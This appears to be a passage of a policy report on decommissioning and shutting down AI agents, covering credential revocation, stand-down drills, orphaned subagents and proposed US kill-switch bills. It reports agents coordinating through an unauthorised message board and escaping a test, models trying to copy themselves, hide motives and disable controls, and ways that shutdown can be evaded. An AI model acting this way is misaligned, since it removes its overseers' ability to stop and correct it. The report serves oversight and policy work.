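The engineer stopped the database agent in a hurry, but companies also remove agents deliberately, when a better one arrives or the job has ended. Many companies will have to do this, since 53% had adopted AI agents in a KPMG survey of more than 200 senior leaders at large American companies, cited by IT Brew.

Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, advises first reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity, including how people or programs activate it and which other agents it interacts with. Staff then map what depends on the agent and plan its replacement. He recommends deactivating the agent without deleting it, so that staff can quickly restore it if something breaks.

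The review would find nothing for an agent that last ran 90 days ago, as many idle agents did, and would miss a job due to run at the end of the year. Help Net Security's column on retiring agents recommends searching separately for jobs the agent has scheduled and tasks it has passed to others.

Next, staff have to revoke the agent's access. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, an AI company, recommends giving each agent its own key, which staff can disable at the provider's end without affecting anything else. Staff also have to remove trust between systems. For example, a setting in Google's cloud may accept tokens that Microsoft's Entra identity service has issued to the agent. If the setting remains, something else could use it to gain permissions it should not have.

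Experts disagree about what to keep. Will Pocknell of Insight, another technology company, describes cleaning up until it is almost "as if the agent never existed". The Help Net Security column warns that routine clean-up destroys evidence. In its example, an agent helps decide who gets a loan, and two years after the agent is replaced, a rejected customer's lawyer asks why the customer was turned down. To answer, the company needs to know which model and instructions the agent used that day, what data it saw and which rules applied. The best compromise seems to be keeping the evidence but deleting anything that would let the agent act, since an archived agent with a working key can still edit a database.

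The column also proposes recording two times for each retired agent: when the company disabled its identity, and when anything last acted under it. If the second is later, something is still using the agent's access. This test is useful only if the agent did not share its identity with other programs.

### The stand-down drill

An organisation can run the same test in advance, as part of the stand-down drill that Homeland Security Newswire recommends for teams of agents. The article advises keeping agents off real systems until they pass, because an instruction to stop does little if an agent can keep using its tools.

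Testers could run a drill for the ten agents on a copy of the databases. They would disconnect one of the three subagents, stop the lead, and try every agent's credential after the time limit had passed. They would also search the databases' own logs for later changes, because a log that an agent cannot edit is stronger evidence than the agent's report that it has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults when testing a group of agents, including unavailable subagents and delayed responses. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the people in charge notice them, so the testers could leave one subagent running on purpose and see whether anyone finds it.

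The drill should last at least until every scheduled job in the register has had a chance to run. If credentials last 15 minutes each and can pass down two generations, a check at 12:20 might find agents still working that would stop by 12:30. Watching for an hour would be long enough for these agents but would miss the nightly job.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate without having started one another. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the agents were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. A register of who started whom would have listed about 1,200 unrelated agents, and stopping one would not have stopped those it had persuaded to join in. A drill should therefore include every agent that shares a channel or workspace with the team, and operators should be able to stop the whole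 group at once.

### What the proposed laws would cover

If the retailer's own controls fail, the company that runs the agents' model may still be able to stop them by turning the model off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would require the largest developers to keep that ability. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The retailer would have no duties under the bill.

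Such a company would need to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to act, and officials would check that it complied. Incidents that could trigger an order include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding from monitoring, pursuing a goal nobody intended, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

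The bill does not mention subagents, successors or copies, but its definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, which could cover an agent. Subagents may be the easiest to stop, because they need a model to decide what to do next. If the company turns off the model, every subagent that runs on it stops, including any not listed in a register. A subagent that uses another company's model would continue, and so would the nightly job, which uses no model.

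A copy of the model outside the company's control is harder to stop. The bill treats unauthorised access by a system to its own weights as a loss of control, so the secretary could issue an order. But the order would go to the company, which may be unable to turn off a copy on somebody else's computers.

Officials could read the revenue test as applying to each model separately. A successor would then be exempt at first, because it earned nothing in the year before its release. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap.

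An obedient agent that leaves orphaned subagents behind might not trigger an order. The database agent, for example, did not sabotage or hide anything, and its subagents were pursuing the goal the retailer had set. The bill also does not require shutdown rehearsals, although the rules made under it could.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

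Three other proposals overlap with it. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let companies decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The other two appear in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

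| Proposal | Power or duty to halt | Copies and created agents | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Large developers must be able to shut systems down, and officials can order it | Not named, though the definition of an AI system could include agents | In committee, 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Developers must install a kill switch | Kennedy's description covers the model and leaves both open | Senate blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |
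| FRONTIER Act (House) | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Concerns the company's development work, not agents already running | Introduced in July, with sponsors still revising it in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House) | None; asks the US standards institute, NIST, for ways to discover and control agents | Guidance on tracking agents could include those that other agents create | Announced on 9 September, not yet introduced a week later |

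The Stop Rogue AI Act would probably help the retailer's engineer most, even though it doesn't require anyone to stop anything. The other three concern models and their developers, whereas she needs to find three subagents.

The government also used an existing power on 12 June, when the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline, as Lieu recounts. Any orphaned agent that relied on one of those models would have lost access to it, but all their other users lost access too.

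### Objections to an off-switch

Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. Because people can choose among a vast number of models and agents, he would have each organisation control its own agents and defend itself against others. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the House bill does not propose a single button. Each company would carry out orders on its own systems, and the government would have no direct access to its servers. Rebholz's main objection still applies, because agents that run on models outside the bill would keep running.

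Another objection is that shutting down a model could harm people who depend on it. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked the fast-track vote, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt most such software, but a prescription tool could still fail if the large model behind it went offline. To limit such harm, the bill asks officials to consider slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Moving a service might keep a hospital running, but it could also give an orphaned agent a new model to run on, so operators would have to stop the agents first.

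An agent might also disable the switch. Semafor reported that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable such controls. This is a good reason to put the switch outside the agent, in the credential service, the gateway or the company's servers. A switch there still fails if the agent can reach those systems, and it cannot stop a copy that has already left them.

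Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the mandate. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the government is unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against cyber attacks, and that companies might do only the minimum it requires instead of competing on safety. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. Lieu adds that the June directive shows the need for a procedure, because officials had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

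Thierer's worry about a false baseline seems the stronger one for orphaned agents. A company could meet the House bill's requirements by showing that it can turn off its model, without ever testing whether a customer can stop one tree of agents and leave everyone else's running.

The attack that prompted the bill might not have triggered its emergency powers either. Covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test no longer met that definition once the agents got out.
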